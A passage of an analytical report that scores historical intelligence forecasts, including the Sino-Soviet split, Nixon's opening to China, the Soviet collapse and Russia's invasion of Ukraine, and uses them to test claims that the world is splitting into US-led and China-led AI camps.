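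After Stalin died in 1953, Mao and the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to disagree about how to build communism and how much to risk in confronting the West. Khrushchev wanted better relations with Washington. Mao told a party congress in May 1958 that China could lose half its people in a nuclear war and still rise afterward. That year he also launched the Great Leap Forward, a crash program that moved peasants into giant communes. Soviet leaders disliked the communes, and disliked even more that some of their satellite states praised them. China also wanted an atomic bomb, which the Soviet government refused to supply.

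### The joint estimates from 1952 to 1962

Officers from the CIA, the State Department and the armed services drafted each estimate together, and a committee of the agencies approved it before it went to the president. In September 1952, while Chinese and American troops were fighting in Korea, the agencies rejected the popular view that China was a Soviet puppet. Their estimate, printed in the State Department's *Relations Between the Chinese Communist Regime and the USSR*, lists what might eventually weaken the alliance: Soviet attempts at control, arguments over aid, the border areas, competition for influence over Asian revolutionaries, and different priorities in the struggle with the West. Nearly all of these played a part in the later split. But the agencies expected shared ideology and goals to far outweigh them for the next two years.

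They repeated that judgment, with growing qualifications, until late 1960.

| Date of estimate | What the agencies expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1952 | Common ideology and aims far outweigh friction for two years | The alliance held |
| March 1954 | The two remain closely allied through mid-1955 | The alliance held |
| January 1956 | No significant weakening of ties at least through 1960 | Soviet experts left China in July 1960 |
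| March 1957 | "Highly unlikely" that either side lets conflicts impair solidarity through 1961 | Bitter quarrels by 1960 |
| May 1958 | China "almost certainly" stays firmly aligned with Moscow for five years | Public estrangement by 1963 |
| July 1959 | Interests are harder to reconcile, but neither side has a "feasible alternative" to the alliance | Bitter quarrels within a year |
| August 1960 | Discord has risen sharply, but cohesion stays stronger than division for five years | The agencies reversed themselves in four months |
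| December 1960 | A genuine resolution of the basic differences is unlikely | Relations kept getting worse |
| February 1962 | The chance of avoiding a split that year is no better than even | Close to a formal break by year's end |

American intelligence agencies were right when they forecast that the Sino-Soviet alliance would hold in the short term. *Communist Courses of Action in Asia Through Mid-1955*, an estimate from March 1954, covered little more than a year, and the alliance easily lasted that long. The agencies were wrong when they made much the same forecast for a five-year period.

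The estimate of May 1958, whose conclusions appear in the State Department's *Communist China*, was the most confident that the alliance would last. Every agency with a say agreed to it. The agencies also expected China's economy to grow through 1962 at about the pace of the previous five years, in the same month that Mao's party congress endorsed the Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine. In forecasting China's contacts with non-Communist countries, they explicitly assumed "a general continuance of present Bloc and Western policies." Extrapolating from the recent past led them to wrong forecasts about both the alliance and the economy.

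#### A rough score

Abbot Smith, a senior official in the office that produced the estimates, admitted that when trainees asked for its score, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing." He tried to explain why in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). A rough score is still possible if each forecast that the alliance would hold is assigned a probability of 90 percent, the Canadian analysts' figure for "almost certain." The two short-range forecasts then get Brier scores of 0.01, and those of 1956, 1957, 1958 and August 1960 get 0.81 each. Lower is better, and a coin toss would get 0.25. But the four bad scores count one mistake four times, because the same quarrel proved all four forecasts wrong.

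Postwar alliances have rarely ended, so predicting that the Sino-Soviet alliance would last was not foolish in itself, but nobody in 1956 could have known how rarely they would end. An analyst who had used the prewar rate would have given the break a 33 percent chance over five years and scored about 0.45, which is poor but much better than 0.81.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on what counts as the end of the alliance. The 1950 treaty was still formally in force when the border fighting began in 1969. Judged only by formal alliances, forecasters who predicted no change were right throughout.

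### The analysts who read the propaganda

The minority worked mainly from published material. Two CIA units, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service and the Foreign Documents Division, monitored and translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers. Their analysts compared how Soviet and Chinese media treated the same subjects. In April 1952 they reported differences over Soviet aid to China's war effort in Korea and over China's rank in the Communist world.

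In 1953 Philip Bridgham, Arthur Cohen and Leonard Jaffe studied the cool Soviet response to two Chinese claims, that Mao had added something new to Marxist theory and that his methods suited the whole colonial world. They argued that any deterioration in Sino-Soviet relations would probably appear first as disagreements over theory. By November 1954 American monitors were using the word "conflict" to describe differences over how fast China should industrialize and how strongly Moscow should back it in Asia.

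The method depended on knowing how Communist parties criticized one another. They rarely named their target, and instead attacked someone else or argued over history. In April 1960 the Chinese journal *Red Flag* published "Long Live Leninism," which condemned only one foreign leader by name, Tito of Yugoslavia. Many Western readers doubted that the article meant relations with Moscow had reached a new low, but within a month Smith told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that it expressed China's bitterest disagreement with Soviet policy so far. Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, later confirmed in his memoirs that the Soviet Union was the target.

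Soviet silence about China was also evidence of the split. The CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations*, a briefing text from August 1960, notes that Moscow radio had offered its home audience no comment on Chinese affairs for more than five weeks, apart from harmless items such as cultural events. Chinese economic progress and Soviet aid had until then been staple subjects.

In 1956, after the Chinese press had criticized the Soviet response to uprisings in Poland and Hungary, the CIA set up the Sino-Soviet Studies Group to work on the question full time. The group combined China and Soviet specialists under Ray Cline and Walter Southard. Southard had served in China as a naval intelligence officer, and a Chinese Communist liaison officer in Nanjing had repeatedly expressed hatred of the Russians to him. According to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Heretics in the CIA*, the group worked more like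 a university department than an intelligence office. It could propose its own research questions and wrote mostly for other analysts.

The group's main series of studies, named Esau, began in June 1959 with one on Soviet attitudes to communes. In the CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on World Communist Strategy* (September 1960), the group traced the argument over how to fight the West back to about the autumn of 1957. If that dating is right, the quarrel had already begun when the agencies made their confident forecast in May 1958.

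Documents that neither government published at the time support the analysts on the main point. In September 1956, Mao complained to Yugoslav Communists that he had quarrelled a lot with Stalin in Moscow, according to minutes of the conversation. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that he warned colleagues in 1954 that conflict with China was inevitable, though a memoir written after the event is weaker evidence.

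The early analysts still deserve more credit as observers than as forecasters. They reported strains without giving a probability or a date, so nobody can score their accuracy. Ford says the first reports "were no clarion calls." He was also one of the dissenters, and he doesn't count how many other unorthodox warnings of the period proved wrong.

At least one minority view that went against the official judgment was wrong. James Angleton, head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, believed Anatoly Golitsyn, a Soviet defector who claimed that Moscow and Beijing were staging their quarrel to deceive the West. A few officers went on believing this for years after 1963.

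### Why the joint estimates lagged

There was little hard evidence of a split until 1960. To a busy official, it seemed speculative to claim that two allies were drifting apart because one country's newspapers had been cool about the other's ideology. More visible facts suggested that the two were still close, since the Soviet Union had armed China in the Korean War and was helping to build its industry.

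The drafting process then weakened the warnings that analysts could support. In late 1959, Ford and his colleagues proposed an estimate on the new difficulties, but some members of the board that supervised the estimates were reluctant to have one. Ford wrote the first draft of what became the August 1960 estimate, and those board members insisted on softer judgments while the agencies were agreeing on the text. Analysts also ran risks. One who refused to recant received a poor performance report and left his office. A senior official in a competing office tried unsuccessfully to have the Studies Group disbanded.

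The third obstacle was the belief in a single Communist bloc. After Mao's victory in 1949, purges of the US government removed many officials who might have argued for a subtler view of China. In 1958 Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, wrote that China's leaders "slavishly follow the twists and turns" of Moscow's line.

Better-informed people held a more careful version of this belief. In HuffPost's *Two Shades of Red*, a specialist on the Soviet Union at the time recalls accepting that Marxist-Leninists had disputes and even killed each other over them. But he thought they ultimately believed in the same thing, so analysts should be slow to call the conflict real.

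At a meeting in 1960, the CIA's senior experts on Communist theory told the dissenters that they had "19th-century minds" for seeing a clash of national interests between China and the Soviet Union. The experts explained that Communist doctrine treated some contradictions as antagonistic and others as not, and that this one was not. They took the doctrine so literally that they left no room for the ordinary motives of states. This was roughly the opposite of mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as one's own side does.

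Until 1960, much of the published evidence was consistent with either a dispute within a lasting alliance or a coming split. Ford thinks the dissenters foresaw the split because they knew Chinese and Russian history, including how many old conflicts lay behind the polemics and how little the Chinese party owed to Moscow. His explanation is plausible, but he is one of the analysts it credits.

### What changed the estimates in 1960

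In July 1960 Moscow abruptly ordered its experts to leave China within the month. In their estimate of August 9, US intelligence agencies still expected cohesion between the two countries to prevail. CIA briefers were then citing Yugoslav and Western press reports of the withdrawal.

Ford gives most weight to a large number of secret documents. During 1960 Soviet and Chinese delegates attacked each other at a series of Communist gatherings, the last of which was a conference of 81 parties in Moscow in November. American and several friendly intelligence services obtained copies of many of the angry letters the two parties had circulated. The new evidence also included Khrushchev's denunciation of the Chinese as "madmen" who wanted war. In September Dulles told the National Security Council about an 84-page Soviet directive warning that China might lose its aid.

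The agencies changed their view in the estimate of December 6, but they hedged and still expected the alliance to hold together against the West. By May 1963 they had accepted the dissenters' long-standing argument that the dispute arose from incompatible national and party interests.

The secret letters mostly confirmed what analysts had worked out from newspapers and radio, but also gave them documentary proof to show skeptics.

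### Doubts at the top

Senior officials doubted the split for longer than the agencies did. In December 1959 Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be faking the discord. In June 1960 he asked the CIA's deputy director whether he was "completely sure" the difference was real, and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates asked the same thing. That month President Eisenhower told Chiang Kai-shek that none of the world leaders he had met saw a split coming. John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the idea "with a grain of salt" in October. As head of the CIA in July 1963, he granted that the differences were great but still didn't expect a final break.

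Scholars were hardly more willing to predict a split. In 1961, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, called talk of a prolonged or worsening split "naive," according to ChinaTalk.

President Kennedy asked three of the most respected American experts on the Soviet Union to comment on the February 1962 estimate, and they answered that May. George Kennan, the diplomat best known for the idea of containing the Soviet Union, expected "a certain easement" of the dispute in the coming months, because a world divided into two armed camps left China and the Soviet Union little choice but to repress their differences. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, was inclined to agree, but he also saw "not the slightest sign" of any adjustment in the basic elements of the dispute, which is hard to reconcile with Kennan's forecast. Llewellyn Thompson accepted the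 estimate's general line but thought it somewhat exaggerated the chance of a break and underrated the chance of a temporary accommodation.

Kennan was wrong about the direction of Sino-Soviet relations. Prozumenschikov's *The Sino-Indian Conflict, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Sino-Soviet Split*, which draws on Russian archives, describes 1962 as a year of "further intensification of the discord." Thompson's forecast was better. In January 1963, CIA researchers wrote in *The State of Sino-Soviet Relations at the New Year* that the two parties were close to openly denouncing each other's leaders, a step that would mark a rupture. By that definition, there was no split in 1962, so the agencies' even odds get a Brier score of 0.25. The agencies had underestimated the danger of a split for years, then slightly overestimated how soon it would happen. The CIA researchers still thought an open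 break was probable "sooner or later," but declined to predict when.

In March 1963 Kennan, by then ambassador to Yugoslavia, reported to Washington that Tito, who had himself broken with Moscow, had told him he couldn't understand why the Americans underestimated the Sino-Soviet rift.

### How long policy took to respond

American policymakers wanted a Sino-Soviet split well before they believed one existed. A 1953 National Security Council paper, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan*, stresses the powerful ties between the two regimes and lists weakening those ties among American aims.

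Once officials had the evidence, they slowly began to act on it. In 1961 the State and Defense Departments each set up a group to study the dispute. According to a note-taker at a State Department planning meeting in January 1962, officials there considered the possibilities of a permanent split for the first time, and "you could hear the ice of 12 years begin to crackle." By 1963 State Department officials had hinted in some speeches at a less hostile stance toward China.

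Then the Vietnam War absorbed President Johnson's attention. Because China and the Soviet Union both supported North Vietnam, many officials concluded that the bloc was intact after all, which helped to justify the war. But Bridgham, a former Studies Group member, had already argued in a February 1962 paper for the Pentagon, quoted in a State Department *Editorial Note*, that North Vietnam had gained independence and much more aid because its two patrons were competing for it. This complicates race claim 4, the forecast that countries will sort into an American camp and a Chinese one. A small state between two rivals may gain most by refusing to choose, and a camp that looks united from outside may already be dividing.

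The last doubters accepted the split only after Soviet and Chinese troops fought in March 1969. That August the agencies wrote in *The USSR and China* (1969), an estimate since published by the State Department, that for the first time it was reasonable to ask whether a major war between the two could break out soon. Nixon had doubted the quarrel when he was vice president, but he made use of it in his opening to China in 1972, more than eleven years after the agencies had changed their forecast. Ford doubts that better intelligence could have shortened the wait by much. He thinks the US first had to reduce its commitment in Vietnam, and that a Republican president could approach Beijing more easily than Democrats whom opponents still blamed for "losing" China.

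## How well were later shifts between the great powers foreseen?

American intelligence agencies took until December 1960 to accept that the Soviet Union and China, then allies, were falling out. Eight years later they had the opposite problem, because the United States and China, enemies since the Korean War, were about to start talking.

### The opening to China, 1971 and 1972

On July 15, 1971, President Nixon announced on television that his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had secretly visited Beijing and that he would go there himself. Nixon met Mao in February 1972. The two countries did not exchange ambassadors until 1979, but each now saw the other as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

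US intelligence agencies had not expected China's opening to the United States. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* of March 1969, the month when Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border, they judged major changes in China's international posture unlikely as long as Mao was the dominant figure. Mao was still the dominant figure when he received Nixon three years later, so the forecast was wrong. If "unlikely" meant 20 percent, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64.

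Other people in Washington also thought a thaw would have to wait for Mao's death. A CIA paper from the same year, in the State Department's *Summary of the CIA Response to NSSM 14*, describes a strategy of easing pressure on China, on the assumption that this would encourage "a post-Mao leadership" to reconsider American intentions. Nixon wanted a new China policy before he took office, but according to E-International Relations' *Nixon’s Opening to China*, Mao's ideology and China's isolation discouraged him from expecting one soon. Outside government, the China scholar A. Doak Barnett had urged "containment without isolation" in Senate hearings in 1966, but he did not predict that Beijing would respond.

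The forecast failed partly because analysts treated Mao's hostility as a fixed trait when it depended on his circumstances. The agencies understood those circumstances quite well. In August 1969, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1969) correctly saw little or no prospect that relations between Moscow and Beijing would improve over the next three years. But China's fear of a Soviet attack gave it a strong reason to want better relations with Washington. That same year, Mao had four veteran marshals study China's position, and one of them, Chen Yi, proposed high-level talks with the Americans, but the agencies could not see those discussions.

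The other half of the shift was an American decision, which intelligence analysts don't normally forecast. Douglas Garthoff explains in *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy* that they are supposed to avoid assessments that weigh American plans along with foreign ones. State Department historians trace the first push to Nixon, who within days of his inauguration ordered "every encouragement" for speculation that he wanted a rapprochement. The formal studies he commissioned had little influence on the direction of policy, and he and Kissinger kept the secret trip from most of the government. In 1970, someone who knew Nixon's private wishes could have forecast the shift better than most China specialists.

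This matters for race claim 3, the forecast of lasting rivalry that rules out agreement on AI. American analysts who study only Beijing's intentions leave out Washington's, which will matter as much to the outcome.

### The end of the Cold War

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985. Within seven years, the Soviet Union had given up its hold on Eastern Europe, accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and dissolved. Garthoff, a former senior CIA officer, reviewed the agency's declassified papers on Soviet politics from throughout the Cold War. The papers show a mixed record for these years.

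| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Nothing obliges Gorbachev to compromise substantially on arms control in the next two years or so | He signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles in December 1987 |
| May 1988 | Popular upheaval is likely in parts of Eastern Europe, and Moscow will use force if it must | Upheaval came in 1989, and Moscow did not use force |
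| June 1988 | There is "a good chance" of unilateral Soviet defense cuts by the end of the decade | Gorbachev announced them in December 1988 |
| February 1989 | Gorbachev's policy could speed the "decomposition" of communist rule in Eastern Europe | Communist governments began to fall that summer |
| June 1990 | Moscow will eventually accept some form of NATO membership for Germany | It did so in July 1990 |
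| December 1990 | A nonviolent answer to the secession of Soviet republics is becoming less likely | Moscow used force in the Baltic republics in January 1991, but the final break-up was mostly peaceful |
| April 1991 | A coup may occur and would probably fail | A coup failed in August 1991 |
| September 1991 | The Soviet Union is "dead," and a loose confederation may replace it | It dissolved in December 1991 |

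The successful forecasts are impressive, but most covered only the next few months. The worst errors were about how far Moscow would retreat abroad. Garthoff writes that the 1986 judgments "could not have been more wrong." The May 1988 forecast was half right, but the half it got wrong mattered more, because the Cold War would probably have continued if Soviet tanks had rolled into East Berlin in 1989, as they had in 1953.

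US intelligence agencies recognized the scale of Gorbachev's domestic plans in November 1987. The CIA did not write that his foreign policy had "changed radically" until February 1989, two months after he announced large troop cuts at the United Nations. Garthoff thinks analysts saw that policy as a by-product of domestic reform, a way to buy time abroad, and missed that Gorbachev had also come to think differently about Soviet interests. The analysts could have inferred this from his writings and speeches, but they waited for actions to confirm it.

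Garthoff also describes a bias in analysts' incentives, since they believed it was more prudent to err by being too suspicious of Moscow than by being too optimistic. They gave more attention to threats than to opportunities, and worried about a nuclear attack above all else. Peter Reddaway, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, found a similar fault in CIA work from 1968 to 1981. He thought Soviet leaders acted mostly out of anxiety about their system's weakness, while the agency usually expected them to act with confidence.

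Analysts were too alarmed about what Moscow would do and too confident that its power would last. These errors often go together, because an analyst who overrates a rival's strength will be slow to see it collapse. Someone who now assumes Beijing is both determined and very capable could make the same mistakes.

#### The charge of failure and the defense

In 1991 Stansfield Turner, who had run the CIA under President Carter, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* of "the enormity of this failure" to forecast the Soviet crisis. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had argued in 1979 that the Soviet Union might break apart along ethnic lines in the 1980s, became the agency's best-known critic. He in effect questioned its purpose if an outsider could foresee the break-up a decade ahead.

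The fullest defense is in *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays edited by Haines and Leggett and published by the CIA. In its foreword Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, grants that the intelligence missed some developments but says it "was right more often than not." Robert Gates, deputy national security adviser in 1989, says CIA warnings led the White House to start preparing that summer for a Soviet collapse. In September he asked for contingency plans in great secrecy. But Gates had run the agency's analysis earlier in the decade, and Matlock was writing in a CIA publication, so neither is a neutral judge.

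Garthoff's defense is that events depended on many accidents and that Soviet leaders themselves only partly understood what was happening. Secret sources gave analysts no great advantage. Only two of the ten political analyses reprinted for a 2001 conference on the agency's record had been top secret.

The dates in the table partly reconcile the two sides. By the spring of 1991 the agency was warning of a coup and of republics leaving the union, so it did not miss the collapse. It did miss, until late, that Moscow would let Eastern Europe go, and in 1986 it saw little reason for Gorbachev to change course abroad. The charge that the CIA missed the end of the Cold War is therefore stronger than the charge that it missed the end of the Soviet Union, although critics usually make the second. (The dispute over its estimates of the Soviet economy is a separate one.)

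### Russia and China since 2000

After the Cold War, most Western specialists thought Russia and China would cooperate without becoming close. Bobo Lo, a former Australian diplomat in Moscow, gave a careful version of this view in his 2008 book *Axis of Convenience*. There were good reasons for it, since Russia was the declining partner, its Far East was thinly populated and bordered China, the two countries competed in Central Asia, and their earlier alliance had failed.

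A few people considered that China and Russia might align. Zbigniew Brzezinski, who in 1961 had dismissed talk of a lasting Sino-Soviet split, wrote in *The Grand Chessboard* (1997) that the most dangerous possibility for the United States was a coalition of China, Russia and perhaps Iran, united by "complementary grievances" rather than a shared ideology. He called this possibility remote.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and Western governments imposed sanctions, Russia signed a 30-year gas contract with China, reportedly worth $400 billion, and agreed to sell China advanced air-defense systems and fighter jets. Even so, Defense Secretary James Mattis said in September 2018 that he saw "little in the long term that aligns Russia and China." Four months later, the US intelligence agencies wrote in their annual threat assessment that the two countries were more aligned than at any time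 since the mid-1950s, and correctly expected the relationship to grow stronger over the coming year.

Days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared a friendship with "no limits." Trade between the two countries rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. China bought Russian oil that Europe no longer wanted and supplied machine tools and electronics that Russian arms factories needed. In 2024 the NATO allies called China a "decisive enabler" of the war.

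The skeptics were mostly right about the sources of friction, all of which still exist, but they gave too little weight to a shared opponent. After 2014 China and Russia each had more to fear from Washington than from the other, and research on alliances finds that relations are comparatively stable when two friends have a common enemy. The skeptics also overrated the old national conflicts, perhaps because analysts in the 1950s had underrated them before the Sino-Soviet split.

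The depth of the partnership is still disputed. China has not recognized Russia's annexations, and no treaty obliges the two countries to fight for each other. Beijing denies supplying weapons for the war. Chinese banks grew wary of Russian payments when Washington threatened them with sanctions, and trade between the two countries fell somewhat in 2025. In September that year Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, announced a binding memorandum on a second major pipeline to China, but the two sides had not agreed on a price. All of this is consistent with the view that the partnership is one of convenience. But such a partnership can last, and this one, after more than two decades, has the same effects on other countries as a closer one would.

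### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In early December 2021, *The Washington Post* reported a US intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops, possibly in early 2022. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began six days later.

Few other forecasters were as definite. In the weeks before the invasion, the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project at William & Mary, an American university, polled international relations scholars. Only a little over half expected Russia to use force against Ukraine in the coming year, and a sizable share said they didn't know. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters collectively put the chance of an invasion at roughly even in January and raised it well above that in mid-February as the American warnings became more specific.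 French and German intelligence doubted that Putin would invade, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January that the warnings were causing panic.

The same American agencies then underestimated Ukraine's resistance. Before the invasion, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack. Metaculus forecasters also thought in the first days that the city would probably fall that spring, but reversed themselves within about a week. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv at the end of March. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment on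 my part."

The two forecasts needed different kinds of evidence. A few men in Moscow had decided to invade, and American agencies could detect this from satellite photographs of the troops and information about the war plans. Whether Ukraine would hold depended on the choices of millions of soldiers and civilians, most of whom had not yet made them in December 2021, so spying could not have revealed the answer.

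Analysts had to infer how well Ukraine would resist Russia's 2022 invasion from what they could count, such as tanks and aircraft, of which Russia had far more. They may also have given too much credit to a Russian army that had performed well in smaller wars. Six months earlier, American officials had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where they expected the government's army to hold out much longer than it did. Polls could have helped, since the State Department's small intelligence bureau, which commissions surveys abroad, was more confident than the larger agencies that Ukrainians would fight.

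French officers reasoned that conquering Ukraine would do Russia enormous damage, and concluded that Putin would choose another option. They were right about the damage, which the Americans missed, but they were mirror imaging: they assumed that Putin expected it too. The Americans' error was close to Putin's own, so it did not harm their forecast of his decision.

One war is weak evidence about forecasting skill. If Russian troops had held the airfield outside Kyiv that they attacked on the first morning, the 72-hour forecast might look better. Still, the contrast is relevant to race claim 2, the forecast that Beijing is racing to build AGI. If China's leaders have already decided to race, the decision may have left traces that intelligence agencies can find. If they haven't decided, spying cannot reveal the answer, and analysts must estimate how they would react to events that have not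 happened.

### Have other countries sorted into two AI camps?

By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese camps in race claim 4 each had an organization that could serve as its core.

The American one is Pax Silica, launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. It grew quickly. The United Arab Emirates became the ninth signatory in January 2026, according to Varghese's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. India joined on February 20, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported in June that the European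 Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined. Pax Silica had 24 members that month, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

China's organization is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterward, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the full list.

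On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a third document, the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries among the signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

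The table shows where some countries in India's position, the Gulf and Europe stand. "Not named" means the country is missing from The National's June list, which names 21 of the 24 members.

| Country | Pax Silica (US-led) | WAICO (China-led) | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | No | No |
| Qatar | Member | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not named | No | No |
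| Oman | Not named | Member | No |
| Bahrain | Not named | No | Signed |
| Germany | Member | No | No |
| Netherlands | Member | No | Signed |
| France | Only through the EU | No | Signed |
| Serbia | Not named | Member | No |
| Kazakhstan | Member | Member | No |

The lists support claim 4 less than they first seem to. Only Kazakhstan is in both the American and the Chinese groups, whereas about four countries would be in both if they had joined at random. But wealth explains much of the separation. Washington recruited countries with chip industries, capital or minerals, and Beijing recruited mainly developing countries that want training and technology. Well over half of the world's states are in neither group, even if every EU country counts as a member of Pax Silica.

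Kazakhstan's case shows how little membership restricts a country. It joined Pax Silica on June 25, and in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) its government said it hoped for American investment, data centers and mineral processing. Three weeks later it became a founding member of WAICO. Brazil, Serbia and Senegal combine Western and Chinese memberships differently, by belonging to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which includes the United States (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*).

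#### What countries buy

What countries buy shows their alignment better than the agreements they sign, and the Gulf's purchases lean toward the United States without a break from China. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Those deals suggest that countries are dividing into American and Chinese camps, but a few months later the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the Emirates were increasingly working with China on their AI capacity, and that Americans were worried about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology.

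India has its own strong reasons to keep its distance from Beijing, including a border clash in which soldiers from both countries died in 2020. In November it joined the United States and eight other countries in another supply-chain declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). So India is probably the best example for claim 4 among the large undecided countries. But its alignment over AI follows from an older dispute and doesn't show that AI itself is dividing the world.

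Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that Southeast Asian countries can draw on both sides "to a surprising degree." By September only Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica. Malaysia and Indonesia, which use both American and Chinese technology, had stayed out, but both were founding members of WAICO. Even Singapore's national AI program built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 2025. Anyone can download Qwen, so a government can use it without joining either group.

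American policy has also given its partners reasons to hedge. In June 2026, the same month Pax Silica expanded, the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. A government that relied entirely on those models would have lost access to them overnight.

#### Europe and the Paris Call

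European countries are aligned with the United States on chips but only partly on safety. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." In November, five Pax Silica members (Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) signed the Paris Call. Its signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

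This doesn't make Europe a third camp. Germany did not sign, and the commitments have no deadlines. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France had stayed out of an earlier appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris meeting. Countries seem to be choosing partners issue by issue, which a two-camp forecast doesn't account for.

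A larger study, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. It analyzed 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024 by the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the G20, and concluded that most of the world is rejecting a choice between Washington and Beijing. But the United States and China both belong to the last two forums, which would hardly publish a text telling members to pick a side. The study also comes from a project that set out to challenge the idea of an AI arms race, and its documents predate Pax Silica and WAICO.

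By late 2026, the strong form of claim 4 had not come true. A weaker form has better support, in which most rich countries with a chip industry lean toward the United States and a looser group of developing countries works with China while buying from both powers.

### Wrong about whether, or wrong about when

Some of these forecasters were wrong about when a shift would happen, and others expected something that never happened. Only errors in timing can shrink if the forecaster waits.

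The American papers of 1969 were mostly wrong about timing. They raised the possibility that China and the United States might come to terms after Mao, but the two did so four years before he died. The estimate of May 1988 was wrong about the outcome, since Moscow never used force to save its allies in Eastern Europe. The forecast that Kyiv would fall within days was also wrong about the outcome, since the city did not fall at all.

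A forecaster who predicts an event decades too early can score worse than one who never predicts it. In January 1948 CIA analysts speculated that Stalin's death, if it came at a time of enough other troubles, could lead to "the rapid disintegration of the Soviet regime." He died in 1953, and the regime lasted until 1991. A forecaster who gave a 30 percent chance of collapse every year from 1948 to 1991 would have an average Brier score of 0.099, where lower is better. One who said zero every year would score 0.023, despite missing one of the most important events of the century. Even a steady 10 percent would score 0.028, slightly worse than always saying zero.

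Such scoring penalizes a forecaster who sees a real weakness but cannot date it. One remedy is to ask for a probability by each of several dates. In 1979, for example, a forecaster could have given the Soviet Union a 3 percent chance of breaking up by 1984, 15 percent by 1992 and 40 percent by 2010. Nobody could have dismissed that forecast as a false alarm in 1985, and it would have earned some credit when the country broke up in 1991.

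Someone who has called Russia and China partners of convenience since 2008, without saying when they would split, can always say that the break is still coming. A proponent of claim 4 can likewise reply that the two camps are forming and that late 2026 is too early to judge. That may be true, but the proponent should give a date and state what would count against the claim, such as Kazakhstan still belonging to both organizations and the Emirates still buying from both sides in 2030.

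## How have forecasts about China and its relations with the United States turned out?

Forecasters have made specific predictions about China for decades, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. A Stanford economist expected democracy in China by about 2015, an American general expected a war with China in 2025, and banks' estimates of when China's economy would become the world's largest have shifted back and forth by more than a decade. A few forecasters kept records good enough to score for accuracy.

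### Turning a big question into small ones

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a public site where volunteers forecast questions about technology and security. CSET was trying to get around an old problem. Policymakers are interested in broad questions, such as whether a cold war with China is coming, but these are too vague to score, and questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to interest them.

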